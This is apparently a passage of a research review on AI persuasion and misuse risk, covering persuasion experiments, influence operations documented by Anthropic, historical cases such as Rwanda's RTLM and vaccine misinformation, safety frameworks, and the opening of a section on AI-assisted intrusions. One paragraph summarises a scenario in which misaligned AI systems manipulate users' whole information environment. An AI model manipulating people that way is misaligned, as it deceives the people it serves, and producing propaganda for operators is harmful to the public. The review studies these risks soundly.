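When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the models had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the models made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants felt that the slower models argued less well and taught them less, and these ratings fell nearly twice as far as the ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood.

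The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say in the time available. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The slowed condition doesn't prove that the claims themselves are responsible, since shorter messages contain less of everything and longer waits give people more time to think of objections. But persuasion correlated more closely with the number of claims than with the number of words. Accuracy again mattered little. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up.

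This also helps explain why the newer result differs from the average of the seven older studies. Seven of the 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues analyzed used single messages, where a human writer can take as long as necessary and a model gains nothing from being fast. Those conditions are closer to the ones in which the debaters drew level. Format can't be the full explanation, because the other five comparisons used conversations, and Hölbling and colleagues found no clear difference based on format alone. Their search ended in May 2025, and the most recent model in their data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models and better instructions probably account for some of the change, but there are too few older studies to tell how much.

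Some features of the contest also favoured the AI. Human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, and they could not paste in prepared arguments, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to stop anyone from using another model's text. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they can talk much faster than they type and where warmth and appearance may matter more. Everyone was talking to strangers, so the comparison doesn't apply to a friend or a family doctor, whose opinion may be persuasive for other reasons.

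### From opinions to actions

The experiments so far measured opinions, but persuasion can also cause harm by changing what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. They counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate page, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. In the first experiment, people who had talked to a model about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked about a neutral topic. In the second, which used newer models and different instructions, the difference was 19.7 points.

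Models can therefore change behaviour as well as opinions, but the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, which tested 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second, which compared eight sets of instructions, the correlation was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero.

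Instructing the model to give facts about the issue increased support for the petitions the most but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. Letting the model choose among all the strategies had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would sign had an effect of 21.2 points.

These correlations compare groups, not individuals, so a person's opinion may still be related to whether they sign. The correlations also rest on only 15 groups in the first experiment and eight in the second, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. It would have been especially hard to detect in the second experiment because the effects on signing were fairly similar for all eight sets of instructions.

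However, there is good reason to expect only a weak link between changing people's opinions and getting them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already had. Campaigners call this the difference between persuasion and mobilisation. Someone who already agrees has little room to move on an opinion scale, but may need only a push to act. An experiment that measured only opinions would miss the effect on these people, who may be the easiest to recruit for a cause, good or bad.

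A model that beats debaters at changing opinions might therefore be no better than a person at getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in the last of their four experiments. They gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or to donate, in whole or in part, to Save the Children. Beforehand, the participant chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, a strategy that had worked well in the petition experiments.

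The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, both compared with a chat about something else. The AI's lead therefore extends to at least one kind of action. But the money was a small sum that participants had just received, and signing a petition takes a minute. Neither experiment shows whether a model could talk someone into an act with serious consequences for themselves, such as refusing a medical treatment or breaking the law.

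### How long the effects last

In the study of the four levers, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. Scientific American reported that many participants in the voter experiments still felt persuaded a month later.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from the contest with human experts to rate the same policy positions again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to Claude no longer gave detectably more than the others.

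Some of the effect lasted ten months, which is some evidence that people had really changed their minds. If they had only been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, the effect should have vanished once they forgot the conversation. The size of the remaining shift matters more for judging the danger, and two points is small. A campaign that needed people to hold a belief for a year could not rely on one conversation.

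If a campaign needed people to act only once, within days, it wouldn't matter that their opinions later faded, because a signature or donation would still count. Repeated conversations might also keep an opinion from fading or push it further. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research, and it matters most for people who talk to the same chatbot every day.

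## Why persuasive models have not been shown to sway whole populations

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to talk about politics. A campaign to sway a whole country must first produce material and put it where people might see it. People must then notice it and, if it is a chatbot, agree to talk. Some of them must change their minds and keep the new opinion for as long as it matters, while other people tell them the opposite. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, group these steps into receiving a message and accepting it. They point out that almost all research on persuasion by models has measured only acceptance, because an experiment delivers the message to everyone.

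The losses at each step multiply. If a tenth of a population sees a message, a tenth of those people read it and a tenth of the readers change their minds, the message has persuaded one person in a thousand. A model makes messages much cheaper to produce and can help distribute them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that once a conversation has started, a model changes minds better than human experts do. It does much less to make people pay attention or want to talk, and opponents can use the same model.

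### Production and distribution

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether one person could automate the writing of propaganda. He had four models, each small enough to run on a good home computer, reply to 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum as eight invented characters, ranging from the far left to the far right. One of the four models then rated how well each of the 11,520 replies fitted its character. The characters stayed consistent, and they expressed more extreme views when they had to answer a counter-argument. Olejnik concludes that small groups and even individuals can now produce political content without human supervision. But no human judged the replies, and he did not measure whether they would persuade anyone.

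Influence operations, which are organised and usually disguised efforts to change public opinion, already use models in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine that used the company's model Claude. In one, a single person in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that had Claude invent news in favour of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. It counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 full stories, along with descriptions for an image generator. The operator wanted to turn them into livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok for villagers with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Matching videos appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

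The Kenyan operation was simpler. One person had Claude write posts in batches of 50 that were meant to look like spontaneous comments by ordinary citizens. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The same person used the same template to advertise shops. The operator had already chosen the messages, so Claude mainly contributed volume and a natural tone.

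Three Iranian accounts used Claude for planning as well as writing. Anthropic linked each account to a different state propaganda institution. The operators had the model draft campaign plans, training manuals and lists of targets, work that would otherwise have required an office of staff. They also turned government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages that appeared to come from independent writers. During the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel, one operator attributed false claims to well-known American research institutes. Anthropic saw some of the content on channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, whose followers probably already agreed with it.

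Anthropic rated most of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads. The scale, which Anthropic attributes to the Brookings Institution, has six categories. In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform. In higher categories, it has spread to more places and had more public exposure. Anthropic gave a Two to operations that posted on several platforms but whose content did not spread beyond their own accounts and outlets, and a Four to one whose content aired daily on the radio. It gave a Three to an operation that it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, because a higher rating would have required evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

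| Operation, as Anthropic describes it | What it produced or ran | Category | What Anthropic could confirm about its audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | One | No real people reached |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two | Little engagement |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two | No spread to real communities |
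| Network linked to an Iranian opposition group | Posts, videos and private chats in a real activist's name | Two | The group's own media; engagement unknown |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three | Videos on several channels |
| Iranian state-aligned accounts | Plans, manuals and posts | Three | Sympathetic channels |
| Campaign linked to Emirati officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts, reports and speeches | Three | Activity on several platforms |
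| Pro-Russian content in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Four | Broadcasts, and reuse by local news outlets |
| Russian state-media desks | Articles and broadcast scripts | None given | About 2,000 views for one post; at least one item on air |

The scale is a rough measure of how far content spread, so a high category doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. The Bangladeshi operation received a Three although Anthropic could not show that its videos had spread beyond the accounts that posted them. The Iranian opposition network received a Two although it had television and radio outlets, because those outlets were its own.

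The operations with the widest genuine audiences already had a way to reach them. The Central African one had an FM station that, according to investigators cited by Anthropic, the Russian mercenary company Wagner had founded in 2017. The Russian desks had established news channels. In both, Claude wrote and edited material for an existing audience. The French agency started without an audience and built about 70 news sites, a matching account for each and more than 250 other accounts to comment on their articles. Few real readers responded. The state-backed site in *Generative propaganda* published more articles on more topics after it adopted AI tools, but more articles do not guarantee more readers.

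Operators can fake engagement more easily than they can attract it. The Malaysian platform had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The platform's developer, an Istanbul technology company, was selling the service, so it had a reason to exaggerate the results to its clients. The platform's dashboards showed millions of likes and views, but Anthropic could not verify any of them.

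The small audiences are weaker evidence than they seem, though. Some of these operations may have failed because Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic often finds an operation while its operators are still preparing it, and it disrupted the French network before the sites could build a following. It also cannot see what happens to content after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources and other companies to estimate reach. The nine cases may not be typical, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

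### Attention and willingness to talk

In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues ran an advert on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to chat with an AI about politics. The advert appeared to 8,253 users, of whom 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an August 2026 news feature in *Science* about persuasion by AI, says the feature reported that researchers had offered 8,000 people the dollar and only 73 had held a real exchange. Most of the others probably scrolled past without considering the offer, so the result is a response rate for an advert and doesn't mean that 99% of people would refuse to discuss politics with a chatbot if asked directly.

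For a campaign that has to find its audience through adverts, the response rate is the figure that matters. Of a million people who saw the advert, about 8,800 would write at least two messages. Chen and colleagues had separately paid survey volunteers to talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that American states charge their residents. Support was about 13 percentage points higher straight after the conversation and about five points higher five weeks later, compared with people who watched an unrelated video. If the people who answered the advert were just as easy to persuade, the lasting effect would be:

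**1,000,000 people × 0.88% who talk × 5% who are still persuaded ≈ 440 people**

That is 0.04% of those who saw the advert. A model twice as persuasive would raise the number to about 880. If half the million talked to the original model, the number would be 25,000. A campaign in this position would gain far more from finding people who want to talk than from a better model.

In a second survey experiment, on three policies, Chen and colleagues found no evidence that a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people more than a real campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds. An advert can reach people who wouldn't agree to a conversation, but people at home pay less attention to it than survey volunteers do. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. Chen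 and colleagues used the lowest, which gives about 500 lasting converts per million viewers, close to the chatbot's 440.

Chen and colleagues also compared costs, and their estimates have been repeated more widely than the assumptions behind them. Persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how participants were recruited, and $100 with adverts. The chatbot's lower figure depends on applying the harshest available discount to adverts and none to the chatbot. With the median expert's 14%, the cost of persuading a voter with adverts would fall to about $7. The chatbot's cost would probably rise, since the transcripts showed that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than survey volunteers. Chen and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations. On their evidence, it is unclear which method is cheaper.

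The chatbot was also harder to use on a large scale. The cheapest recruits came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. It had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and the chatbot would have gained about 5,500 votes by talking to all of them. Showing the Meta advert to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would have gained about 57,000 votes. Even that estimate may be too high, because the advert came from a university, and people tend to respond more often to universities than to other organisations.

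Newer models are more persuasive, which changes one part of this calculation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments with seven recent models, in which the models changed attitudes more than standard campaign adverts did. The parity between models and adverts that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 is therefore out of date. Their response rate may be out of date too, because people have become more used to chatbots, but it would have to rise enormously before invited conversations with chatbots reached most of a population.

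The calculation also leaves out posts that people see in their feeds without seeking them out, which Chen and colleagues say might turn out to be more cost-effective. It assumes a single conversation, but a person who talks to the same chatbot for months may come to trust it.

### Persistence and competing messages

Someone who changes their mind in a conversation still has to act on the new opinion before it fades. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in the three election experiments David Rand discussed, about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote if the election were held that day, as did about one in 25 in the United States. Rand cautioned that voting intentions are not votes. After a month, a third of the effect in the United States remained.

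A campaign that reaches people two months before an election may lose much of its effect by polling day, but one that waits until the final week has only a few days to find its whole audience. It could also talk to the same people repeatedly, but it would have to get their attention each time, which is the hardest step.

Participants in the experiments mostly heard one side at a time, but during an election both parties can run the same model with opposite instructions. If each party persuades the same number of people, many individuals may change their minds while the vote totals stay the same.

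A model would change the overall result if one side had an advantage in using it, such as more money, greater willingness to lie or control of the places where people get their news. Control of the news is the most worrying because it removes competing messages and secures an audience. A government that owns the main broadcasters already has that advantage without AI, and a model would mostly let it fill the airtime with fewer staff.

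### Whether the effect is absent or hidden

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results but doubts that they will matter as much as some people claim. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit models' influence "for the foreseeable future", whether the models are used to mislead people or help them.

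Huxiu's summary of the *Science* feature includes two more reasons for doubt. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, points out that new communication technologies have repeatedly set off similar fears, many of which proved exaggerated. Robb Willer, a sociologist at Stanford, thinks people may already be close to the limit of how far they can be persuaded, since humans have studied persuasion for thousands of years. Nyhan's point is a reasonable starting assumption, but it cannot settle what a new technology will do. Willer's is easier to test, and models' large lead over champion debaters counts somewhat against it. However, that lead came mostly from how fast and how much the models wrote, and there must be some limit to how much people will read.

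People who are more worried have three replies. One is that successful covert influence is hard to see. In August 2025, Olejnik wrote that he knew of no confirmed case of a state running a significant operation with a model on a developer's servers. He thought this was because the company could discover the operation or cut it off. A year later, Anthropic had linked several operations to governments, so at least some states had taken the risk. But his reasoning still applies to more careful states. If they run small models on their own machines, no developer will see their requests, and the known cases will disproportionately involve less careful states.

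Secrecy might explain why large operations are missing from the record, but it doesn't show that they exist. An operator can hide how a campaign was written, but the campaign has to reach its audience to work, and if millions of people see it, some journalist, researcher or platform will see it too. These observers may not realize who is behind it, or that the many people who seem to agree are really one operator. Secrecy is therefore a better explanation for why operators go unidentified than for why no campaign with a large audience has been found.

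Calculations of how hard it is to reach an audience apply least well to chatbots that people already use. Bailey and Torres argue that models are increasingly replacing search engines for finding information. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Nobody has to pay these users to start a conversation. Persuasion also might not look like an argument. Huxiu mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose the one it recommended. If they would otherwise have split evenly, the recommendation moved 18% of them.

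A popular chatbot's developer could make it take a side, and perhaps so could a government with power over the developer. Outside campaigners would have to work indirectly. According to Huxiu, companies already tailor web pages so that chatbots will recommend their brands. This danger depends on who controls a few widely used products and whether users would notice a slant, which makes it different from the danger of cheaply produced propaganda. People may also become more resistant with practice. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes research by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington suggesting that people who know more about how models work are harder for them to persuade.

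*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on an online forum, describes a scenario in which AI systems are far more capable and widespread than today's and have aims that conflict with those of their users. Such systems could influence a person's friends, colleagues and social media as well as the person, until they shaped almost everything that person saw. The post also argues that the truth would probably not win out, because people seldom keep an opinion when everyone they trust disagrees with it. In this scenario, the systems would have plenty of people's attention and face few competing messages. But the argument assumes that AI already controls most of what people see, which present-day operators have failed to achieve.

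The remaining reply is that AI-run accounts could create a false consensus. They could talk to one another and to real people, each in its own voice, until a fringe opinion looked popular. Nobody would need to have a long conversation with any of them. Olejnik describes the main paper on these "malicious AI swarms" as a conceptual model without measurements. The French network was a crude attempt at something similar, and its sites revealed their coordination by publishing almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Accounts that wrote independently would be harder to spot, though Olejnik suggests they might still be too consistent, because real people vary more in tone from one discussion to the next.

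Ordinary opinion polls cannot settle the dispute. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, while the advert in the worked example would shift opinion by 0.04 percentage points, so polls could miss dozens of such campaigns. They would probably detect the shift if a popular chatbot moved most of its users several points in one direction, but pollsters could not easily identify the cause, because people who choose a particular chatbot already differ from those who don't.

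A field experiment would be more informative. A campaign could offer its chatbot to voters in randomly chosen districts and compare the official results with those in other districts. If many people used the chatbot and the votes came out the same, Simon's case would be much stronger. A clear difference would show that the effects found in the laboratory also occur outside it. Model updates could provide a natural experiment, since their dates are known. Suppose an update changed how a chatbot answered political questions. If its regular users' opinions then shifted while other people's did not, that would support the worry about chatbots as a source of information. If users' opinions did not follow even a large change in the answers, that would weaken the worry.

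The most useful evidence about covert operations would come from one that investigators discovered through a leak or a defector after it had run for a year or more. If it had reached a large genuine audience without anyone noticing, that would show that the public record misses important cases. If the operators' files showed that they had spent the year posting to one another's fake accounts, the small audiences in Anthropic's cases would look typical.

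## How false beliefs could lead to mass deaths

A misinformation campaign can get people killed without swaying a whole country. It might need to persuade only a few thousand people to attack their neighbours, or a handful of officials that an enemy has launched its missiles. But most people who act on a false belief hurt few others, so persuasion becomes catastrophic only if something else multiplies the deaths, such as organised killing, a contagious disease or a nuclear arsenal.

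### Incitement to violence

In April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Extremists from the country's Hutu majority took over the government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority, and between 500,000 and a million people died by the end of July. RTLM, a popular radio station that Hutu hardliners had set up the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsis and made clear that nobody would punish the killers. An international tribunal later convicted its founders. The convictions do not settle how much of the violence the station caused. Its owners probably put the transmitters where they expected the most support, so violence near a transmitter might have happened anyway.

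Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to get around this problem. Radio reception depends heavily on whether anything stands between the transmitter and the listener, so two villages in the same district, at the same altitude and the same distance from a transmitter, can have different reception if a hill blocks the signal to one of them. The position of the hills is practically a matter of chance, and so, among otherwise similar villages, was which ones could receive the station. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated reception in 1,065 villages from maps and transmitter data, and compared villages within the same district after adjusting for distance and terrain. Villages with better reception did not differ detectably in the other characteristics he checked. To measure participation, he counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised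 violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence as individuals.

Villages with full RTLM reception had 62% to 69% more people prosecuted than villages with none. Reception of the other national station, Radio Rwanda, made no difference. Its broadcasts were much less extreme, so the effect seems to have come from RTLM's content rather than from radio reception itself. Militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbours within ten kilometres could hear RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, roughly 10% of the total, to the station. They include 6,000 militia members who joined because of reception in their own village and 16,000 who joined because of reception nearby.

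RTLM's share of the deaths could be well above its 10% share of the participants. Militias probably did most of the killing, and the 22,000 militia members attributed to the station are 29% of all those prosecuted for organised violence. The court records are not enough to confirm that its share of the deaths was higher.

The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier argued, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, that radio mattered much less than most people believed. He points out that the genocide was national but RTLM's signal probably was not, and that violence began early in many places the station may not have reached. Most of the killing took place in April, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later, though only four of the 34 transcripts he studied definitely come from the first month. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons.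 When asked whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% of those who answered said it had not, and none named it as their main reason. Most had joined after an official, a local leader or a group of violent men approached them in person.

Convicts may lie about their motives, as Straus acknowledges, and people often don't know what influenced them. But his results and Yanagizawa-Drott's are more similar than they appear. Of the convicts, 15% said radio had led them to take part, which is close to Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10%, although the two figures measure different things. Those 15% also tended to have committed more violence and to have led others. Both researchers think the broadcasts influenced a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited face to face. Straus calls the effect marginal but real, and he maintained that view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate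 Radio and Violence?* (2019).

*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) raises a different objection, which is that Yanagizawa-Drott had data on radio reception but not on who tuned in. In the median village, only a tenth of the area had a signal. Danning also found that reception did not help to predict the level of violence in villages left out of the calculation. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 10%. It is weaker evidence that the effect was zero, because the much larger differences between villages could easily hide an effect of that size.

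RTLM already had plenty to broadcast, so a language model would mainly have reduced its wage bill. Unlike a radio station, a model could answer each listener's doubts, and so it might do part of the recruiters' work. The petition experiments showed that models can get people who already agree with a cause to act on it. But Rwanda's recruiters came in person and were often officials or armed men. People who refused had reason to fear for their lives, since militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Straus traces the genocide mainly to a civil war, a state that could mobilise people in every village and a long history of sorting people by ethnicity, none of which a model supplies.

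Evidence from Rwanda suggests that where militias already exist, inflammatory messages can add tens of thousands of participants to mass killing. It also makes the small audiences of known AI propaganda campaigns less reassuring, because a few hundred militia leaders could do more damage than a million casual readers. The audience's existing attitudes also matter. Danning cites research finding that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism and reduced them in places without one.

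### Refusing protection in an epidemic

An epidemic needs no militia. If enough people refuse a vaccine, the disease does the killing, and nobody involved has to want anyone dead.

The clearest small example is Samoa, where two children died in July 2018 because nurses had mistakenly mixed a measles vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. Local opponents of vaccination then campaigned against it on Facebook, as *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* recounts, and coverage fell to 31%. An outbreak the following year caused more than 5,000 cases and killed 83 people in a country of 200,000. The campaigners were not solely to blame, because the government had also suspended measles vaccination for months after the two deaths. The campaign also grew out of a real event, since the injections had killed two children, but parents who heard about the deaths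 had not heard that the nurses' mistake was the cause.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines changed the vaccination intentions of Facebook's 233 million American users in early 2021. In experiments, they showed 18,725 people headlines from 130 stories and measured whether participants still intended to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for one's health. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of every other link, then combined each prediction with Facebook's count of how many users had seen the link.

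Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of all the links. According to CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, flagged posts lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an average of 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Across all 233 million users, this means flagged posts changed the intentions of roughly 120,000 people, and unflagged stories changed those of 5.3 million.

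Many of the unflagged stories came from respected newspapers. The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article whose headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine and that the authorities were investigating why. The article stated that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a link on Facebook never open it. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the link was viewed 54.9 million times, more than six times as many as all the flagged posts combined.

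The ratio of 46 to 1 is for Facebook in those three months, and it could change. Facebook reduced the circulation of posts that fact-checkers rated false, which may be partly why few people saw them. Without such checks, the more persuasive falsehoods might spread further. The estimate also assumes that a headline has the same effect in a busy feed as in a survey, and people who intend to refuse a vaccine may not end up refusing it. An exploratory calculation by the researchers suggests that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the sceptical content.

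The number of people who died as a result is harder to estimate. Vaccination would have saved an estimated 232,000 unvaccinated American adults who died of COVID-19 between May 2021 and September 2022, but misleading stories on Facebook were only one of many reasons people went unvaccinated. Even all 232,000 deaths would be far below the several million in Chin's definition of a catastrophe, although most wars kill fewer people. With a deadlier disease, equally persuasive misinformation could lead to many more deaths.

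A model could readily write the kind of material that did the most harm, since the conspiracy experiments showed that models can mislead people while making few false claims. But the doctor's story spread because a large newspaper published it, and a campaign that used a model would still have to find readers. A popular chatbot that gave slanted answers about vaccines would already have them. To cause mass deaths, the campaign would also need a dangerous disease and a protection that people are free to refuse. Even then, an epidemic lasts for months, so people can change their minds again. Samoa's outbreak ended after vaccination reached 95% of those eligible.

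### A false report in a military crisis

A missile can fly from one continent to another in about half an hour, so the leaders of a state that believes it is under nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. A forged order, an invented threat or a flood of false reports could convince them that an attack had begun or was about to. The limits that make it hard to sway an electorate would offer little protection, because the falsehood would have to fool only a few people for an hour, and a correction the next day would come too late. A false report of an atrocity might also work indirectly, by making the public so angry that a government felt it had to retaliate.

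False news has already caused a brief dispute over nuclear weapons. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed a made-up story in which an Israeli minister had threatened his country with a nuclear attack. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry answered that the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. The story was written years before ChatGPT existed, so some risk from this kind of deception exists even without language models.

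Governments don't usually have to rely on the news. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state and took 38 minutes to send a correction. Many residents believed the warning, but the armed forces had their own sensors, which showed no missile.

Almost nothing about this pathway has been measured. Even in a serious crisis, a false report would have to reach the people in charge, convince them despite their other sources and lead them to act before anyone corrected it. If each step had a 10% chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. At 1% each, it would be one in a million. No war between nuclear powers has begun this way, so there are no past cases to help tell which figure is closer. The persuasion experiments don't help much either, because they tested survey volunteers, whose position is very different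 from that of a general with an intelligence staff.

A model could imitate an official's style, write in the other side's language and produce many reports that seemed to come from independent witnesses. The fake witness reports may matter most, because officials often check a report by looking for a second one. A model could also mislead an official without anyone intending it, since a chatbot consulted during a fast-moving crisis might give an answer as wrong as chatbots' denials of Charlie Kirk's murder. A model does not provide the crisis, the weapons on alert or a procedure that leaves so little time to check.

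### Whether to count manipulation as a catastrophic risk

OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks in its first safety framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also wants a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable and new, and to cause harm that is instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI said it would address persuasion by other means, including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

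Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal of persuasion from the framework the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He also thinks it is generally a mistake to defend only against dangers that one can describe in detail. OpenAI's position is defensible for incitement and vaccine refusal, because people have caused both without AI and nobody has shown that a model makes either much worse. Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger for a military crisis, where the danger could be large even though it hasn't been measured.

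By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. This threshold also requires severe harm, but Google DeepMind set it before anyone had recorded such harm from a model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, uses a broader definition of harm than OpenAI does. It covers manipulation that distorts beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions, and it includes harm to democracy and fundamental rights. An operation that swung an election without killing anyone could qualify under the code, but would meet OpenAI's definition only if it caused enormous economic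 damage. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example of a company framework based mainly on the code's third draft. The framework lists four risks: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The same four appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and uses it as the public summary of its safety framework under the European code. OpenAI therefore assesses harmful manipulation in a formal safety document again, a year after it removed persuasion from its own list. It gave no sign that it had changed its mind about how severe the harm could be, and it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

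## How people use models to attack computer systems

OpenAI kept cybersecurity on its list of tracked risks when it dropped persuasion. There is also much better evidence that attackers who use models reach real victims in hacking than in persuasion. An offensive cyber operation means entering, stealing from or disrupting a computer system without its owner's permission. Criminals and spies did this long before language models existed, so a break-in that involved a model is not in itself evidence of uplift.

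### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually has four stages. First the attacker chooses a target and learns who works there, which systems it runs and what it holds that is worth stealing. Most of this work is reading. A person can study only a few organisations at a time, but an agent can look into dozens in parallel and summarise what it finds.

Then the attacker has to get into the system, either by tricking someone who has access or by exploiting a flaw in the target's software. Tricking people takes convincing writing, often in a foreign language, while exploiting a flaw or building malicious software takes programming. A model can do much of the writing and programming.

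The first computer an attacker reaches seldom holds what they want, so the third stage is moving through the network to one that does. Every organisation's network is different, and an intruder has to make sense of it without help and without raising an alarm. A model can reduce both the time and the expertise this takes. Anthropic reports that criminals who used Claude may often not have understood the networks they had entered, and left the details to the model.

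Finally, the attacker steals files or disrupts a service. A thief may have hundreds of gigabytes of files, and a model can sort them in hours to find the few worth selling or reading. An attacker who wants to disrupt a service has less to read but must know how that specific system works.

The system's owner may notice the attack at any stage and shut the attacker out. Saving labour lets attackers make more attempts, but it doesn't guarantee that any one of them will work.

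### An early trial of phishing

A phishing message tricks the recipient into clicking a link, opening a file or giving away a password. Spear phishing uses messages written for a particular person. Researchers tested language models on spear phishing early because it requires little more than writing and some background research.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 people and recorded who clicked the link. They recruited participants around universities, offered them a $5 gift card and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups and explained the deception afterwards.

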